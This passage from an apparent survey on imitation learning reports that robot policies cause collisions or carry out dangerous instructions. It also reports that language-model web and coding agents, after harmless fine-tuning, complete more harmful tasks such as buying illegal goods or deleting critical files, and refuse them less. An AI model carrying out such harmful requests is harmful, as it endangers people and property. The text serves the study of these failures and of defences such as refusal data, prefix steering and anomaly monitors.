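ABot-M0's success rate varied widely around this average, depending on what changed. It was about 95 per cent with new lighting and 94 per cent with new background textures, 84 per cent with reworded instructions, and 79 per cent with rearranged objects. It fell to 66 per cent when the camera moved and 61 per cent when the arm started from a different pose. These figures don't prove that camera position matters more than lighting in general, because the variations may differ in difficulty and each ran only once.

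LIBERO-PRO is a harsher benchmark. One of its tests swaps the starting positions of an object in the task and another object, and a second test changes the task itself. The table gives percentage success rates averaged over the four task groups. The results for π0, π0.5 and X-VLA on the altered tasks come from the public LIBERO-PRO leaderboard. Their results on the unaltered tasks come from separate runs in *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

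| Model | Unaltered | New object appearance | Objects swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 96 | 21 | 1 |
| X-VLA | 97 | 79 | 1 | 7 |
| RageVLA | 96 | 72 | 59 | 52 |

The last column may be unfair to the older models. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the usual test software takes the instruction from the task file's name, which LIBERO-PRO doesn't change. The software can therefore give a policy the old instruction but score it on the new task. In an independent re-evaluation posted in an online discussion thread, π0.5 scored 26 per cent on new tasks when it received the right instruction. The problem doesn't affect the column for swapped objects, where the instruction stays the same.

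A policy can also act when it should do nothing. In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave their policy instructions from other groups of tasks. The instructions didn't match the scene, but the policy still manipulated the objects. Ordinary demonstrations show an operator completing a task, so they contain no examples where the robot should stay still. Yang and colleagues had to create such examples to train a check that stops the robot.

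### Several changes at once

These tests mostly change one thing at a time, whereas a robot in a kitchen may face evening light, a knocked camera and an unusual instruction together. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, examined whether results for single changes predict the result of a combination. They varied the camera, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, how accurately the arm carries out commands, and the wording of the instruction. For each of 400 starting situations, they applied each change alone and then all six together at the same settings. They did this for six policies at three levels of severity.

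A policy's average success rate under each change doesn't determine how often it succeeds under all of them. Suppose a policy is tested under six changes, one at a time, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time under each. If the same 10 per cent of situations cause the failures every time, the policy passes all six tests in 90 per cent of situations. If the failures are independent, it passes all six in only $0.9^6$, or about 53 per cent. Neither figure determines how often it succeeds when the changes occur together.

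In the worst case, the combined test gave a different result from what the separate tests suggested in 34.5 per cent of situations. Some policies passed all six separate tests in a situation but failed the combined one, while others failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. These two effects can cancel out in the overall success rate, which showed no statistically detectable difference in one case where 29.0 per cent of situations switched. For the policy VLA-JEPA under mild changes, 75 per cent of failures on the combined test happened in situations where it had passed every separate test.

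Some of this switching may be due to chance, since several of the policies act partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara reran those policies and found similar rates of switching. But chance failures would also recur at a similar rate, so the rerun doesn't establish how much of the switching comes from the combination.

### Do policies replay memorised movements?

The 50 demonstrations of each LIBERO task use almost the same layout. A policy can therefore do well by moving its gripper to where the salad dressing stood in the demonstrations, without locating the bottle in the image. Singh and Kanjilal argue that current models have learned to replay trajectories in this way. π0 and X-VLA score near zero on swapped objects, which fits this explanation.

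Their own measurements suggest that claim is too strong for π0.5. They moved the object the arm had to pick up by increasing distances and tested the policy 200 times at each distance. It succeeded in every trial with the object in its usual place, about 60 per cent at 14 centimetres, about 10 per cent at 28 centimetres, and never at 35 centimetres. An arm replaying a fixed path would miss by 14 centimetres when the object was moved that far, so π0.5 must adjust to what it sees. It seems to adjust only within a limited distance of the demonstrated positions, which is more a problem of coverage than of pure memorisation.

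RageVLA extends the coverage by rearranging the demonstrations. A program cuts each one into phases such as approaching, grasping and placing. It puts the objects in new positions and orientations, then moves the recorded hand path with them so that the hand's motion relative to the object stays the same. If $T_e$ is the hand's recorded pose and $T_o$ and $\tilde T_o$ are the object's old and new poses, the new hand pose is

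$$\tilde T_e = \tilde T_o\, T_o^{-1}\, T_e$$

The program runs each new path in the simulator and keeps it if the task succeeds. This process produced 132,610 training trajectories. Singh and Kanjilal also trained a vision component that gives the policy a list of objects and their positions, which are typically accurate to within 3 millimetres.

RageVLA succeeded in 86.5 per cent of trials when the object was 28 centimetres from its usual place along one axis of the table, and in 49.5 per cent along the other axis. The second result includes one task, out of ten, that no policy could have completed because the test file had moved the basket off the table.

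To check whether the policy used the position list, Singh and Kanjilal listed each object at another object's position but left the camera images correct. Success in the original LIBERO layouts fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. A memorised path would have worked best in those layouts, so the policy was following the positions it received.

The researchers didn't test the rearranged demonstrations and the position list separately. However, when they removed the list, RageVLA still succeeded in 69 per cent of trials with swapped objects, compared with 19.5 per cent for π0.5 in the same test software. This suggests that the rearranged demonstrations account for much of the gain, although the comparison isn't clean because the policy still had other information from its wrist camera and had been trained with inputs missing.

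The gains also depend on what the program varied. It never changed the colours or textures of objects, and RageVLA does worse than π0.5 when their appearance changes. All the results come from a single training run in simulation, and the vision component recognises only the objects in LIBERO. The filter has the same safety gap as the benchmark, because the program keeps a path that completes the task even if the arm brushes against something on the way.

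### Successful but unsafe

Suppose a robot arm knocks over a glass while putting a bowl on a shelf. The network may have failed to detect the glass, or detected it but been unable to steer around it. It may also have been able to do both, but nothing in its training favored going around the glass over hitting it. The first problem calls for better vision, the second for better control and the third for different training, so it matters which explanation is right.

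Fan and colleagues looked for such accidents in LIBERO and in RoboCasa-365, a simulated kitchen, without changing the tasks. Software recorded each attempt and checked it afterwards against up to eight limits. Three of them cap contact forces, at 200 newtons. The others forbid:

- moving a bystander object more than 5 millimetres
- tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees
- letting a held object slip downwards, with 2 centimetres as the sign of a slip
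- loading a joint with more than 87 newton-metres
- letting the arm touch itself

A limit applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt limit doesn't apply when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

For each limit, the software finds the moment at which the attempt came closest to breaking it or broke it by most. If $F_t$ is the contact force at step $t$, the margin is

$$\rho = \min_t\,(200 - F_t)$$

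and a negative margin is a violation. To compare newtons with degrees and millimetres, Fan and colleagues convert each violation into a severity between 0 and 1:

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,-\rho)}{\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is 200 newtons for the force limits. A peak of 201 newtons has a severity of 0.005, and one of 500 newtons has a severity of 1. The score for an attempt is its worst severity on any limit, and touching itself always gives the arm a 1.

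On LIBERO, fifteen policies had success rates above 90 per cent, and between 18 and 28 per cent of their attempts were unsafe. In the kitchen, between 38 and 56 per cent of each policy's successful attempts broke a limit. Five of the kitchen policies ran on the same starting situations, and their success rates ranged from 43 to 82 per cent, but their share of safe attempts stayed between 49 and 52 per cent.

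Some of the violations may come from the tasks. On 26 of 58 tasks, even the policy with the fewest unsafe successes had some. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy broke a safety limit, so either the task requires firm contact or the limit is too strict for it. Simulated contact forces are also unreliable, because the simulator smooths out short impacts. A small trial on a real arm checked two kinds of limit and still found that 4 of 26 successes were unsafe.

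Fan and colleagues then used their measurements to retrain π0.5. They selected 607 pairs of successful attempts from 1,600 of the policy's attempts. Each pair had the same starting state and contained one safe and one unsafe attempt, and they trained the policy to prefer the safe one. On new starting states, the share of unsafe attempts fell from 15.0 to 9.2 per cent on average over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent.

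This result helps distinguish between the explanations. The policy had already completed the task safely from each of those starting states, with the same cameras and arm. Some of the safe attempts were probably lucky, but the improvement on new starting states suggests that the policy could already have avoided some of the harm and that its original training had not trained it to do so. The remaining 9 per cent could have any of the three causes.

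### Demonstrations without a collision

Another approach is to make the demonstrations safe. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. For each task, a person marked a few key positions for the robot's hand. CuRobo, a motion-planning program given the location of every obstacle, generated collision-free paths between those positions, and people screened the results. The tasks included reaching around clutter on a table and around a human hand holding an object.

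Eight models were trained on these demonstrations by behaviour cloning. The tests included harder versions of the tasks, with new obstacles or unfamiliar orientations that were absent from training. Any violation ended the attempt and counted as a failure. The best model overall, π0.5, succeeded in 58 per cent of the easiest clutter tasks and 51 per cent of the tasks with unfamiliar objects in a human hand. Its success rate fell most in grasping objects safely, from 79 to 35 per cent when the objects lay in unfamiliar orientations.

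Most failures weren't collisions. The table gives percentages for π0.5 and for the planning program, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Test | Succeeded | Collided | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original layout | 58.0 | 2.7 | 39.3 |
| Clutter, objects moved | 56.3 | 6.3 | 37.4 |
| New objects in a hand, 50 demonstrations per task | 48.9 | 12.7 | 38.4 |
| New objects in a hand, 500 demonstrations per task | 51.3 | 10.0 | 38.7 |
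| New objects in a hand, planning program | 87.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Near obstacles, the policies often stopped, swung back and forth until time ran out, or moved the arm into a position from which it couldn't continue. They also picked up the wrong object when two looked alike. Stopping is better than hitting a hand, but the policies stopped too often to be of much use.

With ten times as many demonstrations, the collision rate fell from 12.7 to 10.0 per cent. At the benchmark's usual 150 attempts per test, that is four fewer collisions, which is weak evidence that more safe demonstrations reduce collisions.

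The planning program's result shows that an arm could avoid the obstacles in most of these scenes. It doesn't show whether π0.5 collided because it misjudged the obstacle's position or because it steered badly, since the program received exact positions and also plans its paths differently. In a separate trial with the obstacles removed, π0.5 took a direct path instead of repeating the demonstrated detour. The policy therefore responds to whether something is in the way, and in this trial it wasn't just replaying a memorised detour. Cui and colleagues report the trial as an illustration, without a success rate.

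The collision rate more than doubled when the objects moved but hardly changed, at 3.3 per cent, when one of them was unfamiliar. Cui and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in understanding the spatial layout. If so, perception is at least part of the problem, though these rates are based on few collisions. Lack of a reason to avoid obstacles is a less likely explanation here than in SafeVLA-Bench, because every demonstration went around them.

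### The same movement in a dangerous place

Sometimes the instruction itself is dangerous. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs scenes in which nearly the same movement has different consequences. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. In another, it has to insert an object into a harmless slot or a power socket.

Researchers trained four models on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe versions of ten tasks, then tested them on both the safe and dangerous versions. On average, π0 completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the dangerous ones. A smaller model, VLA-Adapter, completed 25 and 22 per cent. Success on both versions rose together as training continued, even though no model had received a dangerous instruction during training.

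A low completion rate can also mean that the robot is clumsy, so Chen and colleagues counted an attempt as committed once the hand or the object reached a critical position just before the harm. On the dangerous tasks, π0 committed in 61 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its completion rate. When the instruction was to use the socket, a model called NORA completed the action slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34 against 36 per cent) but committed much more often (62 against 46 per cent). NORA's lower completion rate came from failing at the last step, so it is not evidence of better judgement.

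The pattern was similar on a real robot arm. After training on safe demonstrations alone, π0 completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. The dangerous version of one task involved handing something to a soft mannequin that stood in for a baby, and the robot completed it in 82 per cent of trials.

Chen and colleagues then added demonstrations of refusal. A program generated paths in which the arm begins to respond to a dangerous instruction by approaching the relevant area, then returns to its resting position before the critical point. They mixed these paths with the safe demonstrations in equal numbers. In simulation, the share of dangerous tasks that π0 completed fell from 33 to 4 per cent, and commitments fell from 61 to 6 per cent. On the real arm, completions fell from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent. Performance on safe tasks didn't suffer in either setting.

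The robot only has to stop to avoid harm in these scenes, so poor control cannot explain the failures. That leaves perception and training. After training on the refusal demonstrations, the policy told most safe and dangerous versions apart using the same cameras, so the information it needed was available. The main cause was therefore the original demonstrations, which did not teach it to stop. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered in pairs that look and sound alike, which the policy may not have been able to tell apart.

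Recognising a dangerous instruction can be hard even for a system that doesn't have to move anything. Cui and colleagues asked two models built to reason about robot tasks whether they would carry out various instructions. One model refused 80 per cent of openly malicious requests but only 20 per cent of subtler ones, and the other refused 56 per cent and 36 per cent respectively.

The refusal demonstrations came from the same collection of scenarios as the tests. The results show that a policy can learn to refuse dangers that somebody has listed and demonstrated refusing, but not that it would refuse unlisted kinds of danger.

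### Heat, edges and fragile objects

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added physical hazards to 66 scenes in RoboTwin, another robot simulator. They placed hot pans and fragile objects near the task, set limits on force and clearance, and required the robot to perform some actions in a safe order, such as opening a container before inserting something. Software tracked how close the robot came to each limit throughout each attempt. The table shows the percentage of attempts that ended in each outcome for four policies.

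| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 |

The weaker policies often failed unsafely. More than half of ACT's failures broke a safety limit, compared with 29 per cent of OpenVLA-oft's. Both policies handled heat hazards worst and the order of actions best. In one attempt at lifting a pot, the robot completed the task but spent about 62 per cent of the time too close to a hazard.

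Lyu and colleagues also made the scenes progressively harder in different ways. Tighter spaces and extra hazards worsened the results most. Degraded camera images raised the safety cost well before the success rate fell sharply, which suggests that accurate vision had prevented some of the harm. Rewording the instruction made little difference unless the new wording was ambiguous or malicious.

The test can't isolate the cause of an individual accident. Some of its limits are invisible to any camera, such as a boundary near the edge of the table, and a pan can look the same hot or cold. A policy that crosses such a boundary has failed to perceive it, but it also had no reason to stay away unless its demonstrations did. Tight spaces make both seeing and steering harder, so the drop in performance there could come from either or both.

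Lyu and colleagues conclude that more capable policies are generally safer, but in HazardArena the models did more harm as they became more capable, and in the simulated kitchen the share of safe attempts hardly changed. The results probably differ because the studies involved different hazards. A precise arm hits fewer hot pans by accident, but it also puts a power bank on a stove more reliably when told to. And precision alone won't make an arm leave a salt shaker where it is if its training never distinguished between that and pushing it aside.

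## Experiments with language-model agents trained on recorded tasks

A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to operate websites and software by writing commands. Developers usually train the model to decline harmful requests before they train it on recorded tasks. The later training can therefore remove safe behaviour as well as fail to teach it.

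### What a recorded run contains

A recorded run consists of an instruction and, for each step, the page the expert saw and the action the expert took. The expert can be a person or a stronger language model. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained web agents that received the instruction, their earlier actions and a simplified version of the page's code in which each button and box had a number. The agents output a single line of code, such as a command to click element 7.

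An invented run for the instruction "order two boxes of blue pens" could look like this:

| Step | Page | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page | Search for "blue pens" |
| 2 | Search results | Click the first box of blue pens |
| 3 | Product page | Set the quantity to 2 |
| 4 | Product page, quantity 2 | Click "Add to basket" |
| 5 | Basket with two boxes | Click "Place order" |

Engineers fine-tune the model on such runs, which means that they continue its training on a small, specialised dataset. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If $s_i$ is everything the model receives at step $i$ and $a_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the recorded action, training minimises

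$$-\sum_i\sum_k \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,k}\mid s_i, a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,k-1})$$

Training on recorded tasks is behaviour cloning in which the model writes each action token by token. The page is part of the input, so the model isn't trained to predict it. If the expert wrote down reasoning before acting, the model learns to produce that too. In use, the model writes one action, the software carries it out, and the new page is added to the input for the next step. The agent therefore plans during the task, sometimes writing a few sentences of reasoning before each command.

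*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model trained to predict whole runs, including the pages, can learn both actions and their consequences. But successful runs mostly show the consequences of correct actions.

### After a wrong click

Suppose at step 4 the agent clicks "Add to wish list", which is next to the correct button. The site shows a message that the pens have been saved, along with an empty basket. No recording contains this page. The next recorded action was always "Place order", so the agent may click that or report that it has ordered the pens. It should go back one page, but the recordings never show anyone going back.

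The theory of cloning with discrete actions gives a bound on how often an agent leaves the recorded path, but not on what it does afterwards. A language model has an advantage over a driving planner once it has left the path, because its earlier training included plenty of text about error messages and back buttons. That background alone is rarely enough to complete a task. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three models without fine-tuning, and they completed fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks on two sets of website tests.

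### Learning from the agent's own actions

Zhang and colleagues train the model on the results of actions the expert didn't take. At each recorded state, the model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action. The software executes each one and saves the resulting page, and nobody has to score the outcome.

They used this data in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict the next state $s'$ from the current state and an action, by minimising

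$$-\sum \log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$$

and then clones the expert as usual. In the pen example, it would learn that clicking "Add to wish list" leaves the basket empty. For one set of household tasks, eight alternatives per state turned 21,031 recorded steps into 189,279 training examples. In self-reflection, the model compares the outcomes and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action.

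The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three main models. The SearchQA row instead shows how well the answers match the correct ones.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld, laboratory tasks in text | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
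| TravelPlanner, itineraries | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3, software tools | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench, customer service | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA, questions needing searches | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite, several websites | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods also beat cloning in every test with the other two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, given the same number of training steps. Some gains are small in absolute terms. On WebArena-Lite, the number of completed tasks rose from 8 to 14 out of 165. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the cloned Llama-3.1-8B fell to 63.3 per cent, while the version with world modelling reached 78.1 per cent.

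Seeing the outcomes of alternative actions seems to matter. When the model wrote explanations for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, training on those explanations lowered its WebShop success rate from 47.3 to 25.0 per cent.

These results don't show that the agents learned to recover from mistakes. Every alternative action starts from a recorded state, and the training data stop at its immediate result, so neither method includes a demonstration of what to do on the page with the empty basket. The agents may succeed more often because they make fewer wrong clicks, not because they recover better, and either change would raise the success rate. Collecting the data also requires making the mistakes, which is harmless in a simulated shop, but on a real site a wrong click can place an order.

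Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) independently tested the world-modelling method in *Counterfactual Distillation*, with mixed results. They found no official code, so they rebuilt the method, and they followed it with reinforcement learning. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, this raised success on ALFWorld by about 2 and 3 percentage points for two models, but lowered it on WebShop by about 4 and 6. Zhang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning without earlier fine-tuning did worst on all three tasks where they tried it, including WebShop. But Ge and colleagues used no expert runs and so left out the cloning stage. Their result therefore casts doubt on world modelling by itself more than on the full method.

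Their own method comes closer to teaching recovery. The agent reviews one of its runs, picks the step where it went wrong and writes itself advice. The software returns to that step, and the agent tries again with the advice. The model is then trained to choose the new action without the advice. As with DAgger, the training covers situations that the agent's own actions lead to, but no expert checks the corrections. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the results were mixed with one attempt per task, but with 128 attempts the agents solved more tasks in all four interactive environments. The extra attempts are useful only if the failed ones do no harm.

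Merely keeping notes on past mistakes seems less reliable. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), agents accumulated memories and reflections that did not reliably change how they played.

### Refusals before and after harmless training

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned models on recordings of harmless web navigation or coding, for one pass through the data. They measured how many harmless tasks each model completed, how many harmful tasks it completed, and how many harmful tasks it refused. The harmful web tasks included buying illegal goods and posting abuse on simulated sites, and the coding ones included deleting critical system files. The table shows the percentages before and after fine-tuning.

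| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: Llama-3.1-8B | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| Web: GLM-4-9B | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Web: Qwen2.5-7B | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| Code: Llama-3.1-8B | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| Code: GLM-4-9B | 23 → 73 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Code: Qwen2.5-7B | 70 → 85 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
| Code: GPT-4o-mini | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
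| Code: Gemini-2.0-flash | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but not always because it refused fewer. The share of harmful web tasks that Qwen neither refused nor completed fell from about 83 per cent to 30 per cent, while its refusals rose slightly. Most of its additional harmful completions on the web therefore came from greater skill. Refusals fell most clearly for Llama on the web, from 20 in 63 tasks to 5, and for Llama, GLM and Gemini in coding.

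The results for web agents should be read with caution. The agents' standard instructions told them to try not to reject the user's demands, which probably lowered refusals both before and after training. An automatic check detected refusals by looking for typical phrases, so it could miss refusals worded differently. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* also gives two sets of results for the fine-tuned Llama web agent, which completed 62 per cent of harmful tasks in one and 76 per cent in the other.

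Hahm and colleagues tried to restore refusals by setting the first words of the model's answer. Starting every answer with "I can't" made Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks, but also cut its success on harmless ones from 22.4 to 10.3 per cent. Their method, PING, searches for a better opening. Another language model writes sentences about helping with safe tasks and refusing harmful ones, and a program keeps those that best restore refusals while preserving success on harmless tasks. On average, PING raised the refusal rate for harmful tasks by 68 percentage points on the web and 45 in coding, and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points. It was less effective for Llama in coding, where the model refused only 36 per cent of harmful tasks.

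PING works without retraining, which suggests that the fine-tuned models could still recognise many harmful tasks. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations supports this. It detected harm when the activations were averaged over the input, but not when it used only those at the last token before the answer, where the model starts to choose between refusing and acting.

### Why refusals disappear

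One explanation for the decline in refusals is that the recordings contain only tasks that somebody accepted. Every recorded answer begins with an action, so "always act" fits the data as well as "act unless the task is harmful", just as a rule about the yellow sign fitted the warehouse recordings. Training then makes the models more likely to start with an action, whatever the request. The fine-tuned models' answers did begin with actions more often, but this would also happen if refusals had declined for another reason.

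General forgetting is one such reason. Fine-tuning changes many of a network's connections at once and may weaken earlier training that the new task doesn't use. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two models on school mathematics problems substantially weakened their safety, so the effect doesn't depend on agent recordings. This doesn't rule out the first explanation, because mathematics problems contain no refusals either.

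*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives better evidence of a wider change. Models fine-tuned on harmless tool use did worse on tests of truthfulness, bias, toxic language and hazardous knowledge. A lack of refusals in the data doesn't readily explain worse answers to factual questions. The models didn't lose everything they had learned, since their score on a broad test of academic knowledge didn't fall.

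A third possibility is that models learn to refuse in conversation but don't carry this over to tool use. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. Giving them tools, with no fine-tuning, raised the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, which refused most reliably without tools, the share rose from 13.6 to 18.1 per cent. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 made a tool call in response to between 21 and 44 per cent of harmful requests. According to *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), which part of an agent's input causes the problem is still an open question.

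The change of format helps explain why some agents refused so little before fine-tuning. It can't by itself explain why Llama refused less after fine-tuning, because the test format was the same both times.

### Adding refusals to the recordings

If agents carry out harmful tasks because their training data lacks refusals, adding refusals should help. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) built about 18,700 training examples that combined harmless runs with refusals of harmful agent tasks, and tested three models on 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0 to 80 per cent for Ministral-8B, from 22 to 86 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 53 to 89 per cent for Functionary-Small. Wrong refusals of harmless tasks rose to between 3 and 13 per cent. Qwen and Functionary became better at the harmless tasks, while Ministral became somewhat worse.

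They also trained Qwen without the harmful requests and their refusals. It then refused far fewer harmful tasks, and its score for carrying them out returned to near its original level. So the refusals were necessary for the improvement. But this doesn't prove that a lack of refusals caused the losses in the earlier experiment, since teaching a model to refuse again would also repair ordinary forgetting.

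*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that refusal training teaches surface patterns and can stop agents from completing tasks with several steps. It also argues that the harm in an action often depends on what the user has authorised, which may not be clear from the text. Deleting a folder, for instance, can be routine or disastrous depending on whose folder it is. The objection is strong for cases like that but weaker for openly harmful requests. Two of the three *AgentAlign* models also improved on harmless tasks, which shows that refusal training need not make agents less capable. As with refusal demonstrations for robots, the examples still cover only dangers that somebody thought to include.

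An experiment could separate the three explanations by fine-tuning copies of one model on the same harmless runs and adding a different kind of example to each copy's training data. Each copy would need the same number of added examples and training steps. The table shows whether each explanation, taken alone, predicts that the agent will keep refusing harmful agent tasks.

| Extra examples | General forgetting | Missing refusals | Change of format |
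|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations, with all refusals removed | Yes | No | No |
| Refusals in conversation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusals of agent tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row matters most, because it revisits the model's earlier training but includes no refusals. If the model still refuses harmful requests in that condition, forgetting is the better explanation. The second row can be run with little data. For a related test, *Before Retrieval Begins* used 80 harmful requests with short refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of them involving tools. Each copy should also be tested on harmless tasks, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

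## Tests of safeguards added to learned policies

Ordinary demonstrations leave out much of the information a robot needs to avoid danger, so engineers add safeguards. They can record the expert in more dangerous states, run a monitor that raises an alarm when something looks wrong, or check each planned movement and replace the unsafe ones.

### Pushing the expert towards danger

Random pushes during the recording of expert demonstrations show a policy how the expert corrects small errors, but most don't bring the robot near anything dangerous. In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) pushed the robot toward hazards instead.

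Engineers first supply the failure set, such as the stairwell, and an approximate model of how the robot moves. A program then computes a value $V(x)$ for every state $x$. This is the closest the robot would get to the failure set if it steered as well as possible against the worst possible pushes. If $V(x)$ is zero or less, the robot is in the backward reachable tube. Each step of the recording then goes as follows:

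1. The software picks a random limit on the size of the push, between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. It finds the push within that limit that lowers $V$ fastest.
3. The robot carries out the expert's action plus the push, and the log stores only the expert's action, as with random pushes.

The policy then learns from the log by ordinary behaviour cloning. The limit varies because a full-strength push at every step could drive the robot into the hazard before the expert recovers. In the warehouse, a person going round the stairwell would keep drifting towards it and steering away, so the log would contain corrections made inside the usual two-metre margin.

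Ciftci and colleagues first tested this on a simulated wheeled robot driving between obstacles. When the pushes could reach 20 per cent of the robot's maximum turning rate, the trained policy collided on 19 per cent of trips. When they could reach 60 per cent, it collided on 7 per cent of trips, but its safe trips scored about 6 per cent worse on the cost function. Three kinds of random noise did not improve safety.

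In a second simulation, an aircraft taxied along a runway using only a camera. It left the runway on 66 per cent of runs when pushes were limited to 10 per cent of maximum steering, 63 per cent of runs at 30 per cent, and 11 per cent of runs at 50 per cent. Ciftci and colleagues recommend pushes of 20 to 30 per cent as the best compromise between safety and performance, but in this test 30 per cent barely helped. Engineers would have to find the right limit for each machine by trial.

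The last test used a real quadrotor. A person flew it around obstacles in two layouts, and each trained policy then flew it five times in each of four layouts, two of them new. The cloned policy collided in 11 of 20 flights and the SAFE-GIL policy in none. Having no collisions in 20 independent flights is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent, but the difference between the policies is too large to attribute to chance.

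The pushes go only towards hazards in the failure set. If the engineers leave out the loading edge, the recordings contain nothing about it. Even if they include it, small pushes won't carry the robot there from its usual routes, so somebody would still have to record trips near the edge.

### Corrections during use

Another way to find which states need demonstrations is to run the policy and correct its mistakes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, did this with a vision-language-action model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The robot attempts a task, a person can take over when it goes wrong, and someone labels the attempt a success or a failure. The takeovers are a form of DAgger in which the person decides when to intervene.

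The method, RECAP, also learns from attempts that nobody corrected, using reinforcement learning. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain before the task is complete. Suppose it predicts 400 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 300. The robot is then 50 steps ahead of the first prediction, so the actions in that stretch have a positive "advantage". If the second prediction is 420, the robot is 70 steps behind and the advantage is negative.

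During training, the software labels each action as better or worse according to its advantage and gives the policy that label as an extra input. The policy can then learn from bad attempts without treating them as examples to copy. When the policy is in use, the engineers set the label to "better".

Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. Physical Intelligence separately reports that adding data from its partner Weave to a related model's early training halved the number of human interventions per load of laundry. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that data collected during use can make a robot much more reliable.

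These tests measure reliability at the task, which is only part of safety. An arm that finishes sooner by shoving a cup aside gets a positive advantage unless the person scoring the attempt marks it as a failure. Human corrections can address this when the person notices the cup in time.

As with DAgger, correction can reveal a hazard missing from the demonstrations only after a robot has encountered it, and more general policies will encounter more such hazards. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a successor model can perform tasks that were not in its training data, including using new kitchen appliances. When a robot uses an appliance for the first time, nobody has yet corrected its mistakes with that appliance.

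### Comparing camera images with normal demonstrations

A monitor can check for problems without a list of hazards by using the demonstrations to define what is normal. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents such a monitor, FIDeL, designed to run alongside any learned policy.

FIDeL divides each camera image into patches and uses an existing vision network to describe each patch with a list of numbers. From the demonstrations, it stores the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every number, for every patch and moment of the task. A new value $x$ then has a distance from normal of

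$$\frac{|x-\mu|}{\sigma}$$

If a number normally averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 130 is six standard deviations from the average. FIDeL combines these distances across each patch's numbers, then matches the new image's patches to the stored patches so that the total distance is as small as possible. This matching, called optimal transport, prevents a slight movement of an object from counting as a large change. FIDeL repeats the comparison for every stored moment and uses the smallest total as the anomaly score, so a robot that is only slow doesn't trigger an alarm.

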